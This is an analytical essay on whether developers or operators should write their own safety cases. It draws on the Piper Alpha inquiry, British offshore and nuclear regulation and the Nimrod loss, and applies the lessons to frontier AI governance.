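# Should the Developer or Operator Write Its Own Safety Case?

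## What it means to write, own, review and accept a safety case

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for its intended use and surroundings. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since taken it up. Offshore oil and gas adopted it after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster recommended that the operator or owner of every installation prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance, according to the guide to the 2005 offshore regulations published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. More recently, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose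 models of the day), have included safety cases in their safety policies. In each of these fields, someone has to decide whether the company that makes or runs a dangerous system should also be the one to argue that it is safe.

### The parts of a safety case

Many writers on AI start from the definition used by the UK Ministry of Defence, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case. The Military Aviation Authority (2019), in *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, divides such a case into an operating context, an argument and a body of evidence. The Authority, which regulates British military flying, complained that people who prepare safety cases often pile up evidence without explaining how it supports the conclusion, and in its view even good test reports prove nothing without an argument.

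Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch what a case for an AI model could look like. Cut down to one top claim and two supporting claims, it runs roughly as follows:

- Top claim: opening the model to anyone with a free online account poses no unacceptable risk. "Unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
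  - Supporting claim: a model below certain capability "red lines" cannot cause an event of that size. Evidence: a consultation with named experts on where the lines belong.
  - Supporting claim: this model is below the lines. Evidence: a report on capability tests, and a report by external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults).
- Assumption: later improvements to the model stay within a fixed buffer, which allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Past that point the developer must prepare a new case.

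Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it would be good enough for a real model. It shows why the argument matters, because the two supporting claims can fail separately. The tests could be flawless and the model still dangerous if the experts drew the lines in the wrong place. The author also has the burden of proof, since the reader of a safety case presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

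Somebody has to define "safe enough". For a British nuclear site, the law largely sets the standard by requiring the company to reduce risks to as low a level as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer may take the standard from its own safety framework, a company policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The developer would then be arguing that it met a standard it chose itself, so Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to justify the thresholds as well as show that the developer kept to them.

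Sources also disagree about when the writing starts. *Safety cases* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for inspectors, describes a case that begins in early design, mostly as principles and statements of intent, with evidence added through construction, operation and decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for leaving out most of this process and treating a model as safe to release because the developer's tests at release found nothing wrong. An aerospace engineer, they say, would point to the design decisions that made an engine safe. Buhl and colleagues do take deployment as their main example, though they mention that some industries start earlier. The timing affects who can write the case, because an outsider who arrives a month before release could write about test results but would struggle to write about three years of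 design choices.

### Four jobs

A safety case involves four jobs between the finished design and the running system, and different people can do them. The author does the analysis and writes the argument. The owner adopts the case, keeps it accurate and acts as it describes. The reviewer checks the argument and evidence and reports any problems. The decision-maker accepts or rejects the case.

British offshore law assigns each of these jobs to a specific party. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a production platform prepares the safety case and sends it to the competent authority at least six months before the platform starts operating. For oil and gas, that authority is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, and the platform may not operate until they have accepted the case. The operator must then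 follow the procedures in its case that may affect health and safety or the environment, and can be prosecuted if it does not.

A verifier does part of the reviewing, examining the parts of the platform whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. The verifier must be competent and independent, which rules out anyone who is or has been responsible for what is being checked. The operator must note and consider the verifier's reservations before telling the authority that those parts are suitable. Since the verifier looks mainly at the plant and its technical documents, judging the safety case as a whole falls mostly to the authority.

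This reviewer has little legal responsibility. HSE states in its enforcement guidance on *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, the predecessor rules, that the independent competent person has no duties under them. The operator or owner has the duty to run an effective verification scheme. When the authority wants a change under the 2015 regulations, it directs the company to prepare revisions rather than writing them itself, explains why each is necessary and allows at least 28 days. If it then rejects the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the installation must stop operating.

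In nuclear practice, an organisation can own a safety case that others wrote. ONR holds that the legal responsibility for an adequate safety case stays with the duty holder (the organisation on which the law places the duty), even if someone inside it has the title of "safety case owner". To own a case, the organisation must understand its assumptions and limits, be able to manage risk with it, and involve the people who will use it in preparing it. It must also have the technical ability to understand and act on safety case work that others have produced, which implies that others may produce some of it. In a separate inspection guide, ONR expects a site's licensee to have criteria for choosing contractors for safety case work, and to arrange for checking, approval and ownership. ONR calls a company that buys in such work competently an "intelligent customer", and says that it keeps "a clear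 line of sight to the safety case".

Proposals for AI use a similar division. Buhl and colleagues describe a process inside a single company, in which one team writes the safety case, a second team reviews it and senior management decides. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a process in which a writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. Neither proposal assigns ownership separately, presumably because both assume that the developer owns the case. The single-company process separates the jobs much less than offshore law does, because everyone involved works for the same management.

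### The developer and the operator

"The company" can also mean two companies. The developer designed and built the system, and the operator runs it day to day and controls how people use it.

The developer and operator of a military aircraft are usually different organisations, a manufacturer and an air force. The Military Aviation Authority's model safety case centres on two claims, that the aircraft is "safe to operate" and that it is "operated safely". The manufacturer holds much of the evidence for the design, while the people who fly and maintain the aircraft provide the evidence on how they do so. The Authority's 2025 proposal on airworthiness assessments follows the same division, with a separate assessment that justifies the design and feeds into the wider safety case. Ownership of that wider case changes between acquisition and service, though the manufacturer is not the owner at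 either stage. The official in charge of the programme is the most appropriate owner while the Ministry is acquiring the aircraft. Once it is in service, the Operating Duty Holder, who answers for the risk to life from flying it, owns the case under the Authority's rules on aviation duty holders.

In frontier AI, the same company often develops and operates a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for instance, covers models that OpenAI has deployed to outside users and, for some risks, models that it runs only internally. The two roles separate when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with enough hardware can then operate it. A rule that "the company" must write the safety case refers to one firm for a hosted chatbot, but for a published model it could refer to the developer or any of thousands of operators,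 and the developer and operators know different things.

### Five readings of the claim

Even when the company is clear, "the company must author its own safety case" can mean at least five things. From the weakest demand to the strongest:

1. The company is legally responsible for the case.
2. The company signs the case and must keep to it.
3. The company's staff do the analysis.
4. The company's staff write the text.
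5. Nobody else writes a competing case.

The demands are ordered by how much work each one stops other people from doing, but a company can meet a later demand without meeting an earlier one. For example, its staff could write up an analysis that they had bought.

Offshore law requires a company both to take legal responsibility for its safety case and to sign and keep to it. Legal responsibility alone requires very little, since a court can hold a company to a document its directors have barely read. Signing and keeping to the case requires more, because the company then has to run the system within the limits the case describes.

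ONR, the British nuclear regulator, lets a duty holder buy in analysis for its safety case instead of using its own staff, as long as it can understand and direct the work. "Embedded contractors", who train in and work to the site's own arrangements, can also count as part of the site's core safety capability, so "staff" need not mean people on the payroll. But ONR warns its inspectors about routine outsourcing to consultants with little practical knowledge of the system. The official review of a 2006 Nimrod aircraft crash found this fault in poor safety cases.

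The demand about the text is harder to apply than it looks because ONR uses "safety case" for the whole body of documents, from a summary report at the top down to operating instructions, maintenance schedules and training records. An operator will produce many of those records whoever drafts the summary, so nearly every safety case already has mixed authorship. Since June 2026, ONR has asked duty holders to be open about any use of AI in drafting a case and to oversee what it produces. Duty holders may therefore submit passages that no person drafted, but they are still responsible for them.

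The demand that nobody else write a competing case restricts everyone else without adding to the company's own duties. For example, it would stop a regulator from commissioning a risk case, in which a separate team argues that the system is not safe enough.

It is therefore consistent to accept the demands about responsibility, signature and analysis and to reject the ones about text and competition. Suppose that a platform operator's engineers identify the hazards, calculate how a gas fire would spread and choose where the fire walls go. A consultancy turns their work into a readable argument, the engineers correct it, and the operator signs it and runs the platform accordingly. The regulator also pays a second team to argue that the platform is unsafe. The operator has still done its own thinking and is liable for the result, even though a consultancy wrote the text and another team argued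 against it. The main objection is that people find the gaps in an analysis only by writing it up themselves, so an operator that gave the drafting to a consultancy would miss some of them. This is a factual claim about how engineers learn, and whether it is true could depend on the industry.

The table shows who could do each job under four kinds of authorship. Only the first row follows current law. The other rows show one plausible way to assign the jobs.

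| Authorship | System | Writes | Owns | Reviews | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Offshore platform | Operator | Operator | Verifier (plant); authority (whole case) | Competent authority |
| Company | AI model | Developer's safety case team | Developer | Internal team or outside reviewer | Developer's board, or a regulator |
| Third party | Offshore platform | Engineering consultancy | Operator | Operator's engineers; a second firm | Competent authority |
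| Third party | AI model | Outside assessor | Developer | Developer's engineers; a second assessor | Developer's board, or a regulator |
| Regulator | Offshore platform | Authority's staff | Operator | Operator's engineers; outside experts | The authority again, or a separate official |
| Regulator | AI model | Government AI institute | Developer | Developer's engineers; outside experts | A separate regulator or minister |
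| Adversarial | Offshore platform | Operator (safety case); separate team (risk case) | Operator (safety case only) | Each side checks the other | Competent authority |
| Adversarial | AI model | Developer (safety case); separate team (risk case) | Developer (safety case only) | Each side checks the other | Developer's board, or a regulator |

A system's safety case has the same owner whoever writes it, because only an organisation that controls the system can keep promises about it. A consultancy cannot maintain a platform's fire pumps, and an outside assessor cannot restrict who uses a model. If a third party or regulator writes the case, though, ownership could become a formality unless the company meets something like ONR's conditions and understands the case it has adopted.

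A regulator that writes a safety case and then accepts it is judging its own work, and would fail the test of independence that offshore law applies to verifiers. An AI developer would fail the same test if its board approved a case that its own staff wrote.

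## Why the Cullen inquiry made operators write their own safety cases

British offshore law separates the company that writes a safety case from the authority that accepts it. The separation comes from the 13-month public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen. His November 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all.

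### The disaster and the inspections before it

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, run by Occidental Petroleum (Caledonia). Explosions and fires destroyed it on the night of 6 July 1988 and killed 167 men. Sixty-one survived, most by jumping into the sea or climbing down to it on ropes or hoses.

Most of the equipment stayed on the seabed and key witnesses had died, so Cullen had to choose the most likely of several explanations for the first leak. Vielvoye (1990) summarised that explanation for the oil trade press. During the night shift, one of the platform's two pumps for condensate (a light liquid from natural gas) tripped. The crew tried to start the other pump, which was out of service for maintenance, not knowing that workers had removed a safety valve from its pipework. The metal plate covering the opening was not leak-tight, so condensate escaped and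 exploded. The explosion cut the main power and disabled the control room. The fire-water supply failed soon afterwards, and larger explosions followed.

Platforms use a permit-to-work system to prevent this sort of mistake. Workers must get a permit from a central point before they work on the equipment, so that jobs do not clash. On Piper Alpha, the night crew did not learn about the missing valve from either the permit system or the shift handover. When the report came out, John Wakeham, the Secretary of State for Energy, told the House of Commons that the permit system had also broken down in an earlier accident, for which Occidental was convicted and fined (Hansard, 1990).

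Occidental kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control while divers were in the water, a practice unique to Piper Alpha, and continued to do so after a recommendation to change it. Even if the pumps had been running, scale would have blocked many of the nozzles meant to drench the platform. Many of the men waited in the accommodation block, and nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out.

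In Cullen's view, Occidental had safety policies and procedures, but its staff did not follow them well enough and its managers did not find out. According to Vielvoye, Cullen criticised the managers for a superficial attitude to assessing the risk of a major accident, and for assuming that the permit system worked because nobody had reported a problem with it.

Inspectors from the Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the disaster. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety, since they had missed faults that were easy to find. He partly blamed poor guidance and a persistent shortage of staff. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, told the Commons that the Department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the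 time of the disaster. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980.

The government could have fixed a shortage of inspectors by hiring more, but Cullen also questioned whether this type of inspection could ever be an effective way to assess how an operator managed safety. Wakeham stressed this second criticism and told MPs that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspections "in its own terms". That is hard to reconcile with what Cullen wrote about them, and Wakeham was defending his own department. Cullen seems to have thought both that the inspections were bad and that better ones of the same type would not have been enough.

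### Detailed rules and the whole installation

The rules the inspectors enforced had grown out of an earlier accident. After the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the 1960s, an inquiry pointed out that the government's only sanction for bad safety practice offshore was to revoke the company's licence. Parliament responded with a 1971 Act that created the post of offshore installation manager, with powers like those of a ship's master. Separate regulations followed on operational safety, health and welfare, emergency procedures, and construction and survey.

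Cullen thought that many of these regulations imposed solutions where they should have set objectives. Some had become outdated as technology changed. A company could also focus so much on complying that it neglected wider questions of safety, or avoided a sound new design because the rules did not provide for it.

Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, gives an example of how this can go wrong. A regulation required water spray to cover the whole of a production deck. Pumps could lift only so much water to that height, so full coverage needed fine nozzles, which seawater corrosion kept blocking. Inspectors had the blocked nozzles cleared, but others had blocked by the next inspection. Much of the deck could not sustain a fire anyway. If the company had been free to protect only the areas that could burn, it could have used larger nozzles that stayed clear. A sensible-looking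 rule can therefore do harm, though this does not excuse Occidental for its own blocked nozzles. Cullen called those a long-standing problem and noted that Occidental still had not replaced the pipework.

The old regime also split the checking of a platform among several bodies. The Departments of Energy and Transport both had responsibilities offshore, and Wakeham said that certifying authorities supplied the equivalent of another 450 staff-years annually. They did a lot of checking, but mostly of particular items. The faults on Piper Alpha were in different procedures and equipment: a valve, a shift handover, the fire pumps, the nozzles and the evacuation plan. An inspector who sampled these one at a time could have found several faults and still missed their combined effect.

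Tony Barrell, who led the new offshore regulator, described the safety case as the remedy for this. He wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that the new regime was designed to avoid looking at particular hardware or activities in isolation. A safety case has to cover everything done on the installation or in connection with it, and how those activities interact.

Wakeham argued in a Commons debate against having the government write better and more complete rules instead (Hansard, 1991). Installations vary so much, he said, that nobody could write a rule for every situation, and the attempt would prevent companies from using new safety technology. He added that safety objectives often conflict on a crowded platform, so someone has to find the best balance between them. This seems to me his strongest reason, because even with a very long rulebook, somebody would still have to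 weigh one hazard against another on a particular platform.

Cullen wanted to keep some detailed rules. In a later lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), he granted that specific rules tell people what to do and make breaches easier to prosecute. He also distinguished rules that prescribe a process, such as assessing the risks, from rules that prescribe an outcome, such as a particular safety measure. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has objected that the duty to produce a safety case is itself a prescriptive rule. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that this is true only in a narrow sense, since the company chooses the contents and arguments, subject to the regulator's scrutiny. In Cullen's terms, the law prescribes the process and leaves most of the outcome to the company.

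### What the operator must demonstrate, and to whom

Cullen's first recommendation, which Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote, was that regulations should oblige the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations to the regulatory body. The case would present the results of a formal safety assessment, meaning a systematic identification and analysis of the major hazards. The operator would have to show that:

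- its safety management system, for the company and for the installation, was good enough to make the design and operation safe;
- it had identified the potential major hazards and controlled the risks they posed to people on board;
- people would have a temporary safe refuge in an emergency, and a safe means of evacuation, escape and rescue.

The requirement for a refuge was a direct response to the deaths in the accommodation block, and the requirement about management was a response to the failures in the permit system. Cullen wanted operators to audit their management systems regularly and the regulator to review those audits. Operators would also have to update the safety case regularly and after any significant change.

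The regulations that followed set the standard for risks at "the lowest level that is reasonably practicable". In his lecture, Cullen traces the meaning of this phrase to a 1949 judgment by Lord Justice Asquith. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Asquith said that the owner must do this before any accident. British law had therefore required companies to weigh their own risks four decades before Cullen reported, and the offshore safety case added the requirement to write the result down and defend it.

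This demonstration is meant first of all for the company. In Chapter 17 of his report, on safety assessment, Cullen wrote that the main purpose of a safety case is to make each company carry out a formal assessment and so "assure itself that its operations are safe". *The Purpose of a Safety Case*, a textbook chapter, quotes this sentence. Barrell read Cullen the same way. He wrote that preparing a case would take a great deal of work from managers at every level, and that this was one of the main justifications for the regime. The case was "not simply or even primarily" a means of helping the regulator with its surveillance, but also a way for the operator to understand and control the risks of a particular installation.

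A regulator is still needed when the company is the first to assess its own safety. Occidental's managers had already assured themselves that Piper Alpha was safe, and Wakeham reported Cullen's finding that they were "too easily satisfied". A formal assessment gives managers more evidence than an absence of complaints, but they could be too easily satisfied with that as well.

### The argument in four premises

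Neither Cullen's lecture nor Barrell's paper sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes down to four premises:

1. The operator knows the installation best.
2. The operator alone can control the risk, and so is responsible for it.
3. Preparing the case teaches the operator about its hazards.
4. A competent regulator must still accept or reject the result.

The first three are reasons for the operator to prepare the case. The last limits what they justify, because preparing a case does not entitle the operator to approve it.

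Barrell and Wakeham mostly assume that operators know their own installations best. Wakeham's point about the variety of installations relies on this assumption, as does Barrell's view that the operator should be the first to decide what kind of refuge its installation needs. Barrell also wrote that supervisors and operational staff could contribute their first-hand knowledge, and that operators should consult the workforce on key parts of the case. The people who know the platform best may therefore be several levels below the managers who sign the document. Piper Alpha fits the assumption poorly, since its managers did not know how badly the permit system worked. Evidence from beyond this inquiry is needed to establish whether operators do know their systems best and whether they learn from preparing the case.

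The premise about responsibility combines a fact about control with a judgment about who should answer for the risk. Barrell points out that, in the end, only operators can ensure that an installation has an effective system for managing safety and that people follow it. An inspector may visit once a year, while the operator decides every day which pumps to run and who gets a permit. The judgment is older than Piper Alpha. The Robens committee, which reviewed British workplace safety law in 1972, held that the main responsibility for preventing accidents lies with those who create the risks and those who work with them. Its report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

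Controlling a risk and being liable for it do not alone settle who should write the analysis of it. Cullen's lecture mentions court decisions under the 1974 Act that stop an employer from escaping its duty to protect outsiders by delegating the work to an independent contractor. As in nuclear practice, the company stays responsible whoever does the work.

Cullen's lecture offers two considerations that partly close the gap. The first is that an operator may take less responsibility for safety when the state does too much of the work. A government advisory committee on major hazards warned in 1979 that strongly interventionist licensing tends to move responsibility from the operator to the licensing body. Cullen similarly thought that detailed rules could detract from the responsibility a company ought to exercise. A safety case written by the regulator would presumably have the same effect,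 because after an accident the company could say that it had followed the government's document.

The other consideration is enforcement. The authorities can prosecute an operator that departs from its own safety case, so a court judges the operator by rules it worked out for itself. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". A company that devised its own procedures can hardly complain that an outsider imposed unworkable ones. This is a good reason for the operator to do the analysis and choose the procedures, but a much weaker reason for its staff to write every page, and it is no reason to stop others from writing a critical assessment of the same platform.

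### Why the regulator had to accept the case

Britain already had safety cases on land. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 workers, and two years later a plant in Seveso, Italy, released dioxin. European and British legislation followed, including the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations of 1984, known as CIMAH. The regulations required manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances to prepare a safety case and send it to HSE. HSE could demand more information until it was satisfied, but it did not formally approve or accept the case.

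Cullen recommended stricter rules offshore than the CIMAH regulations set onshore. The regulator would have to formally accept a safety case before the operator could lawfully run the installation, which he said in his lecture was because of the particular hazards offshore. According to Barrell, a company submitting a CIMAH report had to provide certain information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and that it had met certain safety objectives.

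The offshore industry at first welcomed the report. The United Kingdom Offshore Operators Association called it a blueprint for the future and was pleased with its proposals for a single regulator and formal safety assessments, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* (1990). HSE received more than 100 responses to the draft regulations in 1992, and some respondents objected that formal acceptance went beyond what CIMAH required onshore. Others thought the temporary refuge proposals suited only large production platforms, or that the standards for acceptance were too inflexible.

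Barrell replied that those who objected to acceptance had misunderstood Cullen, whose eighth and ninth recommendations explicitly called for it. He then gave two reasons of his own. First, he thought it inconsistent to make a company demonstrate that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. Second, he argued that people offshore deserve more assurance than workers on land because they live and work in an isolated place where a small incident can escalate quickly. The first reason is very broad, since it would apply to any safety case that has to demonstrate something. The second explains why Cullen might have treated platforms differently from chemical plants. Barrell was willing to let operators argue for a refuge that suited their installation, but he refused to make every standard negotiable.

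A better objection would have started from the 1979 warning about licensing. If a platform cannot run without the regulator's acceptance, that acceptance works much like a licence and could also encourage the operator to leave the thinking to the regulator. The offshore rules reduce this danger by making the operator choose the measures and carry the burden of proof, but some workers misunderstood them. Aberdeen University surveyed 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). More than one in five believed that HSE was responsible for producing safety cases, and almost one in four thought the cases were HSE's instructions to companies. The survey covered workers rather than the managers who prepared the cases, so it does not show that companies felt less responsible.

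### Staffing the regulator

A regulator that cannot understand a safety case can only approve or reject it blindly. The Department of Energy had struggled to fill its posts, and Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to a separate division of HSE with its own specialist inspectors. Wakeham said that Cullen had not found that the Department put production before safety, and that the choice of HSE had been a matter of balance.

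The new Offshore Safety Division started in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, including 108 inspectors, and it aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise its budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that the division and the industry agreed on 61 priority cases, or "exemplars", so that staff could learn to assess different types of case and operators could use the feedback in later ones.

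When HSE's assessors had a serious concern about a safety case, they sent the company a written "issue note". According to HSE's evaluation, by the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that the company had to resolve before HSE could accept the case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Companies responded by fitting new or modified equipment, identifying hazards more rigorously and improving the fire protection of escape routes. HSE was evaluating its own work, but the changes to equipment are fairly concrete evidence that acceptance was more than a formality.

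In a limited sample of the notes, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering and another 40 per cent concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. Only 15 per cent concerned management systems, which is a little surprising because Barrell had called the safety management system the heart of the safety case and Cullen had blamed the disaster largely on weak management. Perhaps companies had described their management systems well, or assessors may have found it easier to spot a flaw in a fire wall than in a description of how managers behave.

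### Who must prepare the case

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required the operator of a fixed installation, or the owner of a mobile one such as a drilling rig, to write its safety case. A rig's owner usually supplies the crew and moves the rig between oil companies' wells, so the duty falls on the company that runs the installation, whether it is fixed or mobile. The regulations came into force on 31 May 1993, and from 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case.

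Each installation needed its own case. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* (Wendes, 1992) reports that BP's "Cullen Team" in Aberdeen had to assess 28 installations at the same time. One manager complained to the Aberdeen researchers about writing separate cases for installations of identical design. Many companies hired contractors for the quantified risk assessment, which gives numerical estimates of the likelihood of accidents and deaths, mainly because they lacked the expertise or the staff. This was often the only part of the preparation they contracted out.

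New regulations in 2005 kept the duty to write the safety case on the operator or owner, as HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* explains. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union passed a directive on offshore safety, which Britain implemented through the 2015 regulations. These keep the operator's duty for production platforms and put the duty on the owner for installations that do not produce oil or gas, such as drilling rigs.

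## Whether the operator knows its system best

Cullen's argument requires the operator to know its installation better than anyone else who might write the safety case. Wilkinson (2002), writing as an offshore safety official in Australia, states this directly in *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* He lists the features that all British safety case regimes share, starting with the rule that the operator produces the case. He justifies the rule on the grounds that whoever creates a risk must manage it, and that "only the operator can have the in depth knowledge" to manage the installation safely. He adds that a regulator can never be there all the time, and would not be responsible for running the installation even if it could.

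Wilkinson is comparing the operator with the regulator, and an inspector who visits once a year will of course know less than the people who live on a platform. But the manufacturer, a consultancy or the operator's own maintenance crew might each know more than the managers who sign the case. Even an operator that knows more than the regulator can still know too little. Wilkinson concedes that preparing a safety case is sometimes an operator's first systematic analysis of its installation's design, construction and operation.

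### Design, use and hazards

Knowing a system includes knowing how its makers designed it, how people use it in practice, and what can go wrong with it. Different people tend to know each of these.

The manufacturer usually knows most about the design, because it has the drawings, calculations and test results, and it can pass much of this on. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes how each organisation in civil aviation argues for the safety of the part it knows: the manufacturer covers the design, the maintenance organisation covers the maintenance, and the airline covers the way it flies the aircraft. According to the Authority, this works because all commercial flying takes place in a stable, well-understood setting. Military aircraft do more varied and dangerous work, so one owner has to bring the arguments together. When two organisations fly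 the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each needs its own safety case, because evidence about how one uses the aircraft may not apply to the other. They can still share much of the evidence, because facts about the design stay true whoever flies the aircraft.

The people who do the work know how a system is used. Wilkinson wants the workforce involved because workers know "what happens in practice and why". He also reports that regulators often find a gap between an installation and its safety case. Some well-managed installations have poor safety cases, and some poor installations have cases that make them sound better than they are. An operator can evidently write a safety case without knowing, or without admitting, how its own installation runs. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls a similar gap on the railways.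 Senior executives told Lord Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that the value of their employees' input had surprised them, so they had not already known what their employees knew.

Holding a particular job does not by itself give someone knowledge of hazards. Identifying them requires combining facts about the system's design and use, then imagining an event that may never have happened on that system. An operator with thirty years of safe running has no experience of the accident it most needs to prevent, so a consultant who has studied fires elsewhere may recognise the conditions for one sooner.

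### Occidental and the gas pipelines

Piper Alpha stood at the hub of a network of platforms, and several high-pressure gas pipelines ran through it. In a 2018 speech to the offshore industry, Cullen described three reports that had warned Occidental about a gas fire:

- In 1986, consultants advised that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, and that the pipelines would take hours to depressurise.
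- In 1987, a member of Occidental's loss prevention department pointed to an even greater hazard to the people on board and to the plans for abandoning the platform.
- Earlier in 1988, the facilities engineering manager advised that a fire fed by a large stock of oil or gas could destroy the platform's structural integrity within 10 to 15 minutes.

On the night of the disaster, the gas pipes ruptured within an hour and a half of the first explosion. The crew lost the normal means of evacuation, and the fire destroyed the platform. Cullen thought the reports had predicted what happened.

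Occidental's managers had not accepted that it would. They had rejected seabed isolation valves and fireproofing for the steelwork as impractical, relying instead on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water deluge. The first explosion disabled both. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the Cullen report, likewise says managers discounted an engineering report about a year before the disaster because they trusted the existing protection. According to the Center, depressurising the pipelines would have taken several days, while Cullen said hours in his speech. Either would have been far too long if the steel could fail in 15 minutes.

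Outside consultants had therefore seen the hazard two years before the disaster. They presumably needed Occidental's figures for the size and pressure of the pipelines, but a company can hand over figures without writing the analysis. This counts against the claim that only the operator can have the necessary knowledge. On the other hand, two of the three warnings came from Occidental's own staff, so the operator did know, if "the operator" includes its engineers. The managers who decided what to spend money on had the same information but drew a different conclusion. More knowledge of the platform would not obviously have helped them, since they lacked a serious assessment of the hazards they had already heard about. Cullen said they had relied on "merely a qualitative opinion".

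Their knowledge of daily practice was worse. Nine months before the disaster, a rigger died after the night shift improvised a lifting job without an additional permit or enough information from the day shift. Cullen notes that the board investigating his death did not examine whether handovers between maintenance shifts were adequate. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about the permit system at a meeting at corporate headquarters early in 1988. Managers still took the absence of reported problems as a sign that the system worked.

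Part of the hazard also lay beyond Occidental's platform. Managers on the neighbouring platforms, which different companies owned or operated, knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble but did not know how badly. They expected to be told if they needed to shut down, but the explosion had cut communications, and they took 30 to 60 minutes to do so. Platform managers had no training in how to respond to an emergency on another platform. Even an operator that knew every pipe on its own installation could therefore miss a danger that depended on what its neighbours would do, which it would have to learn from them.

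### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, led an independent review of the loss and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The fire started in a bay low in the fuselage, where fuel met a very hot air pipe called the cross-feed duct. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source.

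The aircraft had a recent safety case, written mainly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. The review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, divides the work into three phases. BAE Systems did the first two and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. None of the personnel or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, took part, and Haddon-Cave says that very few of them knew the safety case existed.

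The results were poor. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors that bear on the fire:

| According to the safety case | In fact | What the author needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither | Design |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning | Use |
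| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside them | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts | Current condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings had leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | Maintenance history |

Most of these errors concern the aircraft in service. A flight engineer could have corrected the one about the duct in a sentence, and the Authority treats it as a sign that nobody had checked the safety case with the operator. Maintenance staff could have corrected the figure for leaks. The Nimrod is therefore good evidence that people who run a system know things its designer does not.

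This example also counts against letting the designer write the safety case alone. The mistake about fire suppression concerned the design, which a manufacturer should know best. But the aircraft had changed over decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added the supplementary air conditioning in about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Some of the people who understood those decisions had probably left by 2001. Part of what a manufacturer knows about its own product is held in old records, which its staff can misread.

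Identifying the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft required several kinds of knowledge, and neither the designer's drawings nor the crews' habits would have been enough on their own. On the Military Aviation Authority's account, someone had to know that the fuel valve sat just in front of the bay, that fuel could come out of it during refuelling and run back into the fuselage, and that the duct was hot in flight. Experience in service had already shown how the fuel behaved. The Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed, because both the valve and the duct were working as designed. Haddon-Cave later spoke of a "pure technical failure", which is hard to reconcile with this, although he was contrasting the accident with enemy fire.

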